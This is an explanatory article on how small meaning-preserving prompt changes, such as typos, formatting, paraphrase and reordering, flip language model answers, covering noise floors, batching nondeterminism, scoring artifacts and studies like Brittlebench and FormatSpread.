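# The unpredictability of which prompt changes alter a language model's answer

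## What a prompt change is and what it means to predict its effect

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The prompt is everything it receives before it answers, including instructions, worked examples and the question. Small changes to a prompt that most readers would not notice or would think unimportant sometimes change the answer. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's outputs vary overall under such changes. It matters to anyone who has tested a prompt and wants to keep relying on it, since the next user may type the same request a little differently, or a colleague may tidy the layout.

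Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*. They asked LLaMA 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, which American actor and comedian known as Newman in the sitcom *Seinfeld* also stars in *The Exes*, a series on the TV Land channel. The model correctly answered "Wayne Knight". A close rewording asked for the name of the actor who played Newman and who also appears in TV Land's comedy *The Exes*. This time the model answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star", without naming the actor. Both questions have the same answer and offer nearly the same clues, and if anything, the rewording asks for a name more plainly.

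A meaning-preserving change is an edit, like this one, that leaves the correct answer and the information needed to reach it unchanged. When the model's answer changes after such an edit, the answer has flipped. A flip can go from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another.

### How a prompt becomes an answer

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks and runs of spaces, and gives each one a number. From that sequence of numbers, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the model repeats the computation for the next token.

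A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token. At temperature one, it draws at random according to the computed probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. The computing system can also cause variation between runs, and any test of wording has to allow for such variation.

A trivial edit can change a model's answer when two possible answers have nearly equal probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a probability of 0.41 to the first token of the right answer and 0.39 to the first token of a wrong one. An edit to the prompt alters the token sequence, so every later calculation starts from slightly different inputs, and the two probabilities shift a little, which can be enough to reverse their order. If they had been 0.95 and 0.01, the same shift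 would not have reversed it. This doesn't explain which way a given edit will shift the probabilities for a given question.

*perturber* (Tran, 2026), a paper on an IBM software tool that applies such edits one at a time, describes how various edits change the tokens. A typo breaks a familiar word into fragments that rarely appear together in the model's training data. Replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter also produces different tokens. How much an edit changes the tokens is a poor guide to the harm it does, though. Tran reports that one answer flipped after a doubled space, which lengthened the token sequence, and another flipped after a word was swapped for one commonly confused with it, which left the number of tokens unchanged.

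Few-shot examples and the prompt format come up constantly in this research. Few-shot examples are solved cases placed before the question to show the model what kind of answer the user wants; a prompt without any is called zero-shot. The prompt format, or template, is the fixed layout around the question, including labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:", separators, capitalization, option markers and line breaks. A developer usually chooses one format and uses it for every question, so changing it alters every prompt in a test, while a user's typo alters only one.

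### The kinds of change

Researchers have not agreed on how to classify prompt changes. Tran lists 68 edits in 11 families. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from Meta, uses four groups, and *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses seven types. Most changes fit under five headings.

Typo and spacing changes are ordinary typing errors, such as transposed letters, dropped apostrophes, extra spaces, and words run together or split in two. Formatting changes alter the layout but not the words, for instance by turning a numbered list into a dashed one, breaking lines at a fixed width, or adding blank lines or quotation marks at the start and end of the prompt.

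*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of paraphrase. In one, a model replaces words with synonyms and keeps the sentence structure. In the other, it rearranges the sentence, for example from active to passive, and keeps the words as far as grammar allows.

Changes of order rearrange material already in the prompt, such as the few-shot examples or the options of a multiple-choice question. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites earlier work in which reordering the same examples was enough to cause large swings in accuracy. When options are shuffled, scoring must account for the correct option possibly having a different letter. An option such as "both A and B" no longer works, because it refers to other options by their old letters.

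The last kind of change is adding irrelevant text. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used an extreme form of this by putting about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, built from random letters, in front of each question. Milder forms include a stray sentence in a mathematics problem, web pages on other subjects, and earlier turns of a conversation about something else.

### Whether the meaning stays the same

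A changed answer counts against a model only if the two prompts ask for the same thing, and researchers use different standards for that. Kostić and colleagues require the two versions to be true under the same conditions. Razavi and colleagues require the same "information need". Romanou and colleagues use a more practical test, in which an edit passes if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt keeps everything needed to reach it. Under this last standard, two prompts can be equivalent to a person but reach the model as very different token sequences, and the research is meant to study such cases.

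*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) skips the meaning check for formatting changes, since they leave every word and number in place. Paraphrases need more checking. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one model write the rewordings and discarded those that shared too many words with the original. The same model then judged whether each remaining rewording asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model tested whether the original and the rewording logically implied each other. Human annotators looked at about 1,250 of the surviving pairs, and agreement that the two questions asked the same thing ranged from 92% to 98% across datasets. The disputed share, a few percent of pairs, is about the size of the smaller effects in the study, but Faghih and colleagues report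 that stricter checking did not change their conclusions.

Sameness of meaning seems to be a matter of degree, and whether an edit counts as preserving meaning depends a good deal on the standard used. Romanou and colleagues had a model judge 2,400 questions edited by adding typos, deleting small words, or merging or splitting words, and found only five that had lost crucial information. In one kind of failure, the edit had split or altered a phrase such as "greater than". Tran asked a model the broader question of whether the meaning was the same, and word-level edits passed only 74% of the time, compared with 100% for formatting edits, though these figures are rough because they come from only six source texts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three people rated whether reworded instructions called for the same task. Their average rating was 76 out of 100, for prompts that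 had scored 0.93 out of 1 on an automatic similarity measure.

Some published rewordings arguably change the meaning of the original. In an example from Razavi and colleagues, a model correctly answered "Khartoum" when asked in which city the Blue and White Niles meet. When the question was reworded to ask at which "geographical location" they meet, it answered "Sudan's confluence". That is a poor answer, but the rewording no longer asks for a city. Kostić and colleagues print a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow in which the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", has become "Ladder of necessities", so it no longer names a theory. They had told the rewriting model to keep specialist terms, but it changed this one.

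Across 23 models, Kostić and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, by an average of 7.72 percentage points, compared with 1.64 for rearranging sentences. Romanou and colleagues, who had a model paraphrase the questions, found little or no loss for most of the models they tested. Some of the 7.72-point drop probably comes from lost terminology rather than sensitivity to wording. A scoring program may also fail to recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar words, and *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the sensitivity reported in the literature to such failures.

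### Three things one might want to predict

A claim to predict the effect of a prompt change can mean any of three things, which people often run together:

1. How sensitive is this model, on average, to changes of a given type?
2. Which of these two prompts will score higher on a set of questions?
3. Which particular answers will flip, and in which direction?

Someone who could predict which answers flip, for every question in a test, could add up those predictions to find the model's average sensitivity and the better of two wordings. But knowing the average sensitivity is not enough to tell which wording is better, and knowing the better wording is not enough to tell which questions the model will get wrong under it.

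A model's average sensitivity to prompt changes can be measured and partly predicted, because some patterns hold across models. Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks (standard question sets) and recorded how much the most damaging edit of each type lowered the score. For typos, spacing and similar word-level edits, the loss was between 6.5 and 9.4 percentage points for every model, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.5, which gives a reasonable idea of what to expect from a ninth model. The effect of padding the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or blank lines varied far more between models. The worst such edit lowered GPT-5's score by 0.8 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 21.6.

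The other two questions are harder to answer, for example when choosing between an original wording and a paraphrase. In the zero-shot results of Romanou and colleagues, all three styles of paraphrase lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 74.0% to between 68.3% and 69.4%, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 43.5% to between 45.3% and 46.7%. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrasing raised accuracy by about two points when the prompt had no solved examples and lowered it by three or four when the prompt had some. Each test ran only once, so chance may account for part of these differences. Still, a rule such as "paraphrasing is harmless" or "keep the original wording" would have failed on at least one of these models.

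Predicting which individual answers will flip is even harder. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty about a question helps predict how much its performance on that question will change when irrelevant text is added, but barely helps predict whether it will get better or worse. The changes on individual questions were also nearly uncorrelated between models, so knowing which questions were affected in one model didn't help predict which would be affected in another. Razavi and colleagues built the PromptSET dataset to test whether existing methods could predict which wordings a model will answer correctly, and the methods did poorly.

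### Flips that cancel

Test results usually arrive as aggregate accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and this number can hide flips completely. Suppose a team tries two wordings of a prompt, A and B, on the same 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

| | Right under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Wrong under A | 50 | 250 | 300 |
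| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 70% under both wordings. Yet 50 questions went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, so 100 outcomes changed, or 10% of the test. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, give the general formulas. If *R* questions go from wrong to right and *G* go from right to wrong, then

net change = *R* − *G*, and churn = *R* + *G*.

Accuracy depends only on the net change, here 50 − 50 = 0, while churn is 50 + 50 = 100. With 700 right answers before and after, *R* and *G* must be equal, and neither can exceed the 300 questions that were originally wrong, so accuracy can stay at 70% with any even number of changed outcomes from 0 to 600. Churn still undercounts the flips, because it leaves out wrong answers that turn into different wrong answers. The switch to B also leaves some people worse off, since 50 of the 700 questions that A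 answered correctly, about 7%, now get a wrong answer.

In real tests, accuracy can also stay the same while individual results change. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's result on the original wording of a question with its most common result across all the wordings. For GPT-4o on a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy was 79.2% by either measure, but the result differed on 9.7% of the problems. In their most striking case, a small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, had equal accuracy by both measures on a test of common misconceptions, but 23.1% of its results differed. That figure overstates how often correctness changed, because it also counts changes between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer. Tran found that swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", left accuracy almost unchanged on every model tested but changed around fifty answers on each.

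Deliberate attempts to improve a prompt can also change many answers while barely moving the score. Mitra and Mahmud had GPT-5 revise the instructions for a legal classification task, including their meaning, and tested GPT-4o-mini on 49 cases before and after. The revision corrected eight answers and introduced nine errors, so the score fell by one case although 17 outcomes, more than a third of the test, changed.

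Zhang and colleagues studied how unevenly prompt changes reduce accuracy across questions. They asked each question many times to measure changes in how often a model got it right, and they subtracted an estimate of the change that chance alone would produce. When they added made-up words to the questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4.1's average accuracy changed by 0.0 points, but its accuracy on the tenth of the questions with the largest drops fell by 19.7 points.

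## Measuring a wording effect apart from chance and scoring errors

When a model answers two versions of a question differently, the wording is only one possible cause. The model might have changed its answer anyway on a second run of the same prompt. Or it might have given the same answer twice in different words, and the scoring program accepted only one of them. A tester can separate these causes in four steps:

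1. Keep the model version, the temperature and all other settings fixed.
2. Ask the original question many times and the reworded one equally often, alternating between them so that any change in the service affects both.
3. Score every reply by its meaning rather than its form.
4. Compare the difference between the two wordings with the difference that repeats of the original alone would produce.

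*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that most evaluations run each prompt only once and treat the result as the model's behaviour under that prompt.

### How much chance alone can change

If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, two runs of the same prompt give one right and one wrong answer with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% at *p* = 0.5, 18% at *p* = 0.9, and about 2% at *p* = 0.99. On 100 questions, each of which the model gets right half the time, about 50 outcomes would change between two runs even if the prompt stayed the same.

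Repeating a question makes the measured success rate more precise, but slowly. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the rate measured from 20 answers has a standard error (the typical size of its chance deviation) of 11 percentage points. The difference between two wordings has a standard error of 16 points, so a rewording has to move the rate by about 31 points to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. With 100 answers per wording, 14 points are enough. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, collected 100 answers for each combination of model, wording and text to compare whole distributions of answers. Even with that many, a tester who checks 500 questions individually should expect up to 25 to cross the 5% threshold by chance, and would need fresh runs to confirm any list of affected questions.

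Conclusions about a whole test set need fewer repeats per question, since chance deviations on different questions partly cancel. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty in a score:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Prediction variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it. Repeated runs don't reduce data variance, which comes from having tested these questions rather than others of the same kind. Someone who cares only about a fixed list of questions can ignore data variance, but most people want a result that also holds for new questions.

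Wang also recommends comparing results question by question, which removes much of the uncertainty caused by differences in question difficulty. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points to pass the 5% threshold if only their totals are compared. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeats lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to two wordings given to one model. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, where 50 outcomes improved and 50 worsened, the standard error of the net change is roughly the square root of the number of changed outcomes, √100 = 10 questions, or one percentage point. A net gain of half a point in such a test would be only half the standard error, so chance could easily produce it.

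### The noise floor

Averaging gains and losses largely cancels chance errors, but averaging absolute changes does not, because every deviation counts as positive. If a model answers a question correctly half the time and is tested 20 times under each wording, the two success rates will differ by 12.5 percentage points on average even if the rewording has no effect. The noise floor is the apparent change that run-to-run variation alone would produce in a given test. A measured change is evidence of a wording effect only to the extent that it exceeds this floor.

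In their study of irrelevant text, Zhang and colleagues estimated the noise floor from answers to the unchanged prompt. For each question, they had 20 answers without added text and 20 with it, two for each of ten added texts. They drew two sets at random from the 20 answers without added text, labelled one "original" and the other "changed", and calculated the difference between them. Since both sets came from the same prompt, any difference was due to chance. They repeated this 1,000 times, took the average difference as the noise floor, and subtracted it from the change they had observed when text was added.

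For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the average absolute change was 4.6 points and the floor was 2.2, so nearly half of the apparent effect was noise. The problem is worse for a list of the most damaged questions, because selecting the largest losses favors questions whose runs went badly by chance. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, GPT-5.5 appeared to lose 20.6 points, of which chance accounted for 10.6. As a check, Zhang and colleagues used half of the runs to choose the worst tenth and the other half to measure its loss. The measured loss was 12.0 points, close to the 10.0 left after subtracting the part due to chance.

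How much noise matters also depends on what the tester measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* found that the choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in output quality, and differences between runs of the same model and prompt accounted for 11%. For output quantity, the prompt accounted for only 4% and differences between runs for 34%. If a tester had run each of two prompts once and compared the quantity of output, the difference would mostly have been due to chance.

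### Why temperature zero does not remove the problem

Commercial services can return different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, so one run may not be enough, though many testers assume it is. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Rounding alone would not cause variation, because a chip that repeats the same operation in the same way gets the same result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates this with a matrix multiplication that gives exactly the same numbers 1,000 times in a row.

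The variation arises because a service processes requests from many customers together in batches. The batch size, which a customer can't control, affects the order in which the software adds numbers. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the same request can land in a different batch each time and get slightly different probabilities. Fixing the random seed, which some services allow, doesn't remove this variation because the seed controls only the sampling.

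Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured the effect on a small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*. They computed 32,640 next-token predictions twice, processing each text alone, and found no differences between the two runs. When they processed the texts in batches of 32, the preferred token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%. In all 62, the margin (the preferred token's log probability minus the runner-up's) was below 0.05. With a coarser number format that many services use, 320 predictions changed, about 1%.

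Even such low rates can matter, because a long answer contains hundreds of predictions and one changed token can change the rest of the text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of the written solutions to a set of school mathematics problems differed in at least one place when the batch size changed, though a different solution may still reach the same final answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips also change the output, especially for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

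A short check of repeatability can also be misleading. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens it changed the margin in about 54% of predictions for some batch sizes. A rewording that changes a prompt's length could therefore also change how repeatable its answers are, which is a reason to repeat both versions, not only the original.

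### Scoring errors and the case that sensitivity is an artifact

Repeating a test more times will not correct a scoring program that misreads answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes errors that shrink as a tester averages over more questions, wordings and repeats from errors caused by a fixed choice, such as the scoring method. To detect errors caused by the scoring method, the tester has to score the same answers in more than one way.

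Andong Hua and colleagues did this in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, three multiple-choice and three with free-form answers. They gave each model every question in 12 templates, which varied the instructions, the option markers and the way of asking for a reply, but not the question itself.

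They scored the results by conventional methods and also with a judge, a second language model that received the question, the correct answer and the reply and decided whether the two answers matched. The conventional method for multiple choice ignores the reply and takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. This can go wrong when a template requires a particular form of reply. One of the 12 templates requires the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows the instruction starts with "I", and the probabilities of the bare options at that point may be a poor guide to its choice. The usual methods for free answers are also rigid. One counts shared words, so "Fifty years" earns only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years".

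The scoring method greatly affected how much accuracy varied across templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also prints a range of 0.17, or 17 points, for the judge's scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 0.017, or 1.7 points.) All seven models had standard deviations of 2 points or less on this benchmark under the judge. The standard deviation for Llama 2 7B, an older model, fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the improvement isn't explained by newer models being less sensitive to wording.

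Model rankings also became steadier, though the paper's headline figures overstate the improvement. Hua and colleagues measured how well the rankings under different templates agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time. On ARC-Challenge, agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.95, but the first figure covers four models and the second adds three stronger ones, which make the order easier to reproduce. For the same four models, agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.15 to only 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

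A scorer needs to accept every correct form of an answer, but it does not always have to be a judge. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional program already recognised equivalent formulas, and agreement was 0.96 by either method.

Researchers can also measure sensitivity without deciding which answers are right. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) takes the model's response to one wording of a prompt and calculates how much its log probability changes under another wording. It divides the change by the length of the response and averages over all pairs of wordings. If a one-token answer has probability 0.6 under its own prompt and 0.3 under the other, that pair contributes |ln(0.3/0.6)|, or about 0.69. The index can detect a shift in confidence even when no answer changes, and it counts changes from one wrong answer to another, which accuracy misses. But it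 requires token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Reply format can also still affect the index, since a template that asks for a different style of reply can make the old reply improbable even if the model's choice is the same.

### Brittlebench's measurements

*Brittlebench*, which Meta posted in March 2026 and revised in October, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than *Flaw or Artifact?*. Romanou and colleagues let each model write freely, told it to put the letter of its chosen answer in a marked field, and read only that field. This avoids scoring by probabilities, but a right answer written anywhere else gets no credit.

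They divide the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the question and *P* the version of the prompt. Then

Var(*Y*) = Var<sub>*D*</sub>(E<sub>*P*</sub>[*Y* | *D*]) + E<sub>*D*</sub>[Var<sub>*P*</sub>(*Y* | *D*)].

The first term is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard, and the second is large when the model gets the same question right under some versions and wrong under others. Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, always misses 20, and gets each of the other 20 right under half of the versions. Average accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each unstable question has a variance of 0.25, and these questions make up a fifth of the test, so the second term is 0.05, or 24% of the total. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness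 score, and they report scores of about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

These scores are upper limits on the effect of wording because Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question only once. The 20 unstable questions in the example would look the same if the model got them right half the time regardless of wording. Telling these cases apart requires a third term for run-to-run variation, which they derive but could not estimate without repeated runs. The score also depends on which edits are chosen, since harsher edits raise it.

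The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret. The table lists the average loss, in percentage points, from the most damaging edit of each type to prompts without solved examples. "Added text" means a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.

| Model | Typos, spacing and word edits | Padding at the ends | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
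| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The first column is somewhat exaggerated because it shows the worst of six edits, while the others show the worst of three. The effects of those six edits differ a good deal. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points when the software inserted runs of spaces and 4.3 from typos, but only 0.2 from spaces around punctuation.

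In the GPT-5 row, three very different edits (adding spaces around punctuation, merging words and giving the model a persona) each lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 4.0 points, while padding barely changed it. A single run can't show whether these similar losses are a real effect of the edits or come from something else those runs had in common. A second run on the unedited questions would have helped to distinguish the two. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so the figures don't show how it performs with more.

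Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each edit. A single edit changed the order in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between neighbouring models, which can result from small score changes, since the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models are on average less than two points apart. One such swap among six models gives 0.94 on the agreement scale used earlier. The mildest edit, spaces around punctuation, averaged 0.91, while extra line breaks at the ends of the prompt averaged 0.63, which indicates substantial reordering. But without repeats of the original prompts, nobody can tell how many of the small swaps would have happened anyway.

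Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. In a smaller test on the coding benchmark HumanEval, word-level edits lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because the model copied the broken words into its programs, which then would not run. The answers were wrong, but the low score is little evidence of whether the model had understood the problems.

### Which differences hold

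The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly changed different things. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and layout but left the question unchanged, and they did not test typos. Romanou and colleagues also altered the question itself. The two papers' tests are most similar for careful rewording, where both find small average effects, with GPT-5 as the exception.

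The scoring objection still applies to part of Brittlebench. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out every question for which their program could not extract an answer. The model's accuracy on unedited questions was then 92.0%, compared with 78.6% in the main results, where it ranks below the much smaller Qwen3 32B. Typos, dropped words and extra spaces lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.5 points for the same three edits in the main results. The separate analysis also pooled all questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight, so failures to extract answers may explain only some of the difference between the two sets of results. The edits probably do lower the model's accuracy, but it is uncertain by how much.

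For all eight models, word-level edits lowered scores more than paraphrases did. Romanou and colleagues' confidence intervals for the word-level losses all lie above 3 points, though they account only for the choice of benchmarks and not for variation between repeated runs. The difference depends on how many typos the prompt contains. Their software gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most people make. With minor spelling errors, Chatterjee and colleagues found the opposite order on MMLU, where paraphrases affected seven of eight small models more than misspellings did. So frequent typos do more harm than careful paraphrases, but a single typo may not. Padding has no typical effect.

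Individual answers can still change between right and wrong across templates when people check the scoring. Hua and colleagues had three people check the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates, with one model per benchmark. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest set. This fairly supports their view that templates hardly matter for average accuracy, but the changes in about a quarter of the questions, and nearly half on GPQA Diamond, matter to someone relying on particular answers. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because each answer had many opportunities to change across 12 templates and each template ran only once. Scoring errors are a less likely explanation, since people had read the answers.

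## Searching the space of possible formats

The 12 templates that Hua and colleagues compared are a tiny sample of the formats a developer could choose. A developer who has tested one format or a dozen needs to know how much the scores of untested formats might differ and whether the tested ones help predict them.

### How the choices multiply

Take a multiple-choice prompt with labels such as "Question" and "Answer". Suppose the developer can choose among 5 separators to put after each label, 4 ways of capitalizing the labels, 4 kinds of spacing, 6 sets of option markers (such as letters, numbers or Roman numerals) and 6 ways of enclosing a marker, such as "(A)", "A." or "[A]". Any choice can go with any other, so the number of formats is

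5 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 6 = 2,880.

Testing each format on 1,000 questions would take 2.88 million answers, even if each question were asked only once per format and the wording of the instructions stayed the same. Adding one more formatting choice with three options would triple that number.

### How FormatSpread generates formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced FormatSpread, a program that samples formats and searches among them for the best and the worst. It builds formats with a grammar, a set of rules for combining parts. The basic part is a field, which consists of a label, a separator and a slot for text. In "Passage: [text]", the label is "Passage" and the separator is a colon and a space. In symbols, a field is

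*f*(*d*) *s* [text],

where *d* is the label, *f* is a rule for capitalizing it and *s* is the separator. Other rules join fields together, for instance with a line break or a comma, and number the items in a list of options.

Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same labels. They may differ in separators, spacing, capitalization and option markers. The grammar never replaces a label with a synonym, which avoids most of the disputes about meaning that paraphrases cause. Other rules keep the prompt coherent. For example, if the options change from A and B to I and II, any mention of A and B in the instructions changes too. The solved examples follow the same format as the question, so one changed separator can appear many times in a prompt.

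Some of the resulting formats are ones few people would write, such as a label followed by two colons. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge this and also report high spreads among more ordinary formats.

The spread is the accuracy of the best format tested minus that of the worst:

spread = max<sub>*i*</sub> accuracy(*p<sub>i</sub>*) − min<sub>*i*</sub> accuracy(*p<sub>i</sub>*),

where *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the formats. If three formats score 71%, 64% and 58%, the spread is 13 points. Testing a fourth format on the same questions can widen the spread but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks, so spreads from studies that tried different numbers of formats are not directly comparable.

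### Finding the best and worst formats

Only the two extreme formats determine the spread, so testing mediocre ones at length is a waste. FormatSpread uses a method called Thompson sampling to concentrate on the likely extremes. For every format, it keeps a probability distribution over that format's true accuracy, and each round has three steps:

1. Draw one random number from each format's distribution.
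2. Test the format with the highest number on a small batch of questions it has not yet had.
3. Update that format's distribution with the results.

The distributions are Beta distributions, written Beta(α, β), with mean α/(α + β). A right answer adds 1 to α and a wrong one adds 1 to β, and the distribution narrows as answers accumulate. FormatSpread starts every format with β = 5 and normally sets α so that the mean equals the accuracy of the task's original format. If that accuracy is 50%, every format starts at Beta(5, 5), as if it had already produced five right answers and five wrong ones.

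Here are four rounds with three formats and batches of 20 questions, using invented numbers:

| Round | Draw for A | Draw for B | Draw for C | Format tested | Right answers | New distribution | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.52 | B | 14 | Beta(19, 11) | 63% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.67 | C | 8 | Beta(13, 17) | 43% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.41 | A | 11 | Beta(16, 14) | 53% |
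| 4 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.45 | B | 13 | Beta(32, 18) | 64% |

The search tests C in round 2 because C's distribution is still wide enough to produce a high draw. After C gets eight of 20 questions right, its high draws become rare, and the search tests B more often. Half of the tests go to finding the best format this way. The other half go to finding the worst, using the same distributions but choosing the format with the lowest draw each time, which would mostly be C here. Running B and C on the full set of questions would then accurately measure the difference between them.

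In a trial with 320 formats and a limit of 51,200 answers, Thompson sampling estimated the spread to within 1 point of its true value. Dividing the answers equally among the formats came within 4 points, and upper confidence bound sampling, another standard search method, came only within 11. The search covers only the formats in the sample, so it gives little information about the worst format outside it.

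### The spreads found in 2023

Sclar and colleagues tested two open model families, LLaMA 2 and Falcon, and the commercial GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of solved examples. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA 2 setting. The largest spread was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more solved examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the effect.

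For GPT-3.5, searches through 320 formats found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, at an average cost of under $10 per task. For LLaMA-2-70B, the median was 17.1 points and the maximum 87.6. Different scoring methods may explain part of the gap. The program scored LLaMA by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, a method that Hua and colleagues later found can greatly exaggerate format effects. GPT-3.5's service did not give full access to these probabilities, so the program checked whether the reply began with the expected answer.

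A model scored by the start of its reply can fail by not giving any valid option. When Sclar and colleagues scored the open models this way, median spreads rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Falcon's accuracy under a format correlated at more than 0.93 with the share of its replies that matched any valid option, right or wrong. So Falcon mostly did badly under formats where it often failed to give a recognizable answer. Such failures matter to a developer whose software has to read the reply, but they are weak evidence that the model understood the questions less well.

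The scoring method can change which format looks better. In one task, the model classifies a short passage by the type of stereotype it contains. When the program scored by option probabilities, removing the colons after the labels "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. When it scored by the start of the reply, accuracy was 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without them.

### Whether single features predict the score

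If some separators or capitalization styles were reliably better than others, a developer could pick a good format without a search. To test this, Sclar and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B answer 250 questions under each of 500 random formats, on 31 tasks. They grouped the formats by one feature at a time and compared the groups' accuracies. For instance, they compared all the formats with a colon after the label to all those with a line break there.

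A difference counted as weak if the middle halves of two groups did not overlap, and as strong if the groups did not overlap at all, apart from outliers. The separator after the label made a weak difference on 43% of tasks and a strong one on 22%. The style of option marker, such as letters or Roman numerals, made a weak difference on 45% and a strong one on 10%. Capitalization made a weak difference on 3% of tasks and never a strong one. The brackets around the markers and the spacing before them never made a difference of either kind.

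Capitals can still matter in a particular format. In one, changing the labels "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%. Such effects don't show up in the grouped results, perhaps because lower case helps in some formats and hurts in others, or because it has a small, consistent effect that larger differences between separators hide. The overlapping groups are compatible with both explanations, and the distinction matters because a developer could use a small, consistent effect.

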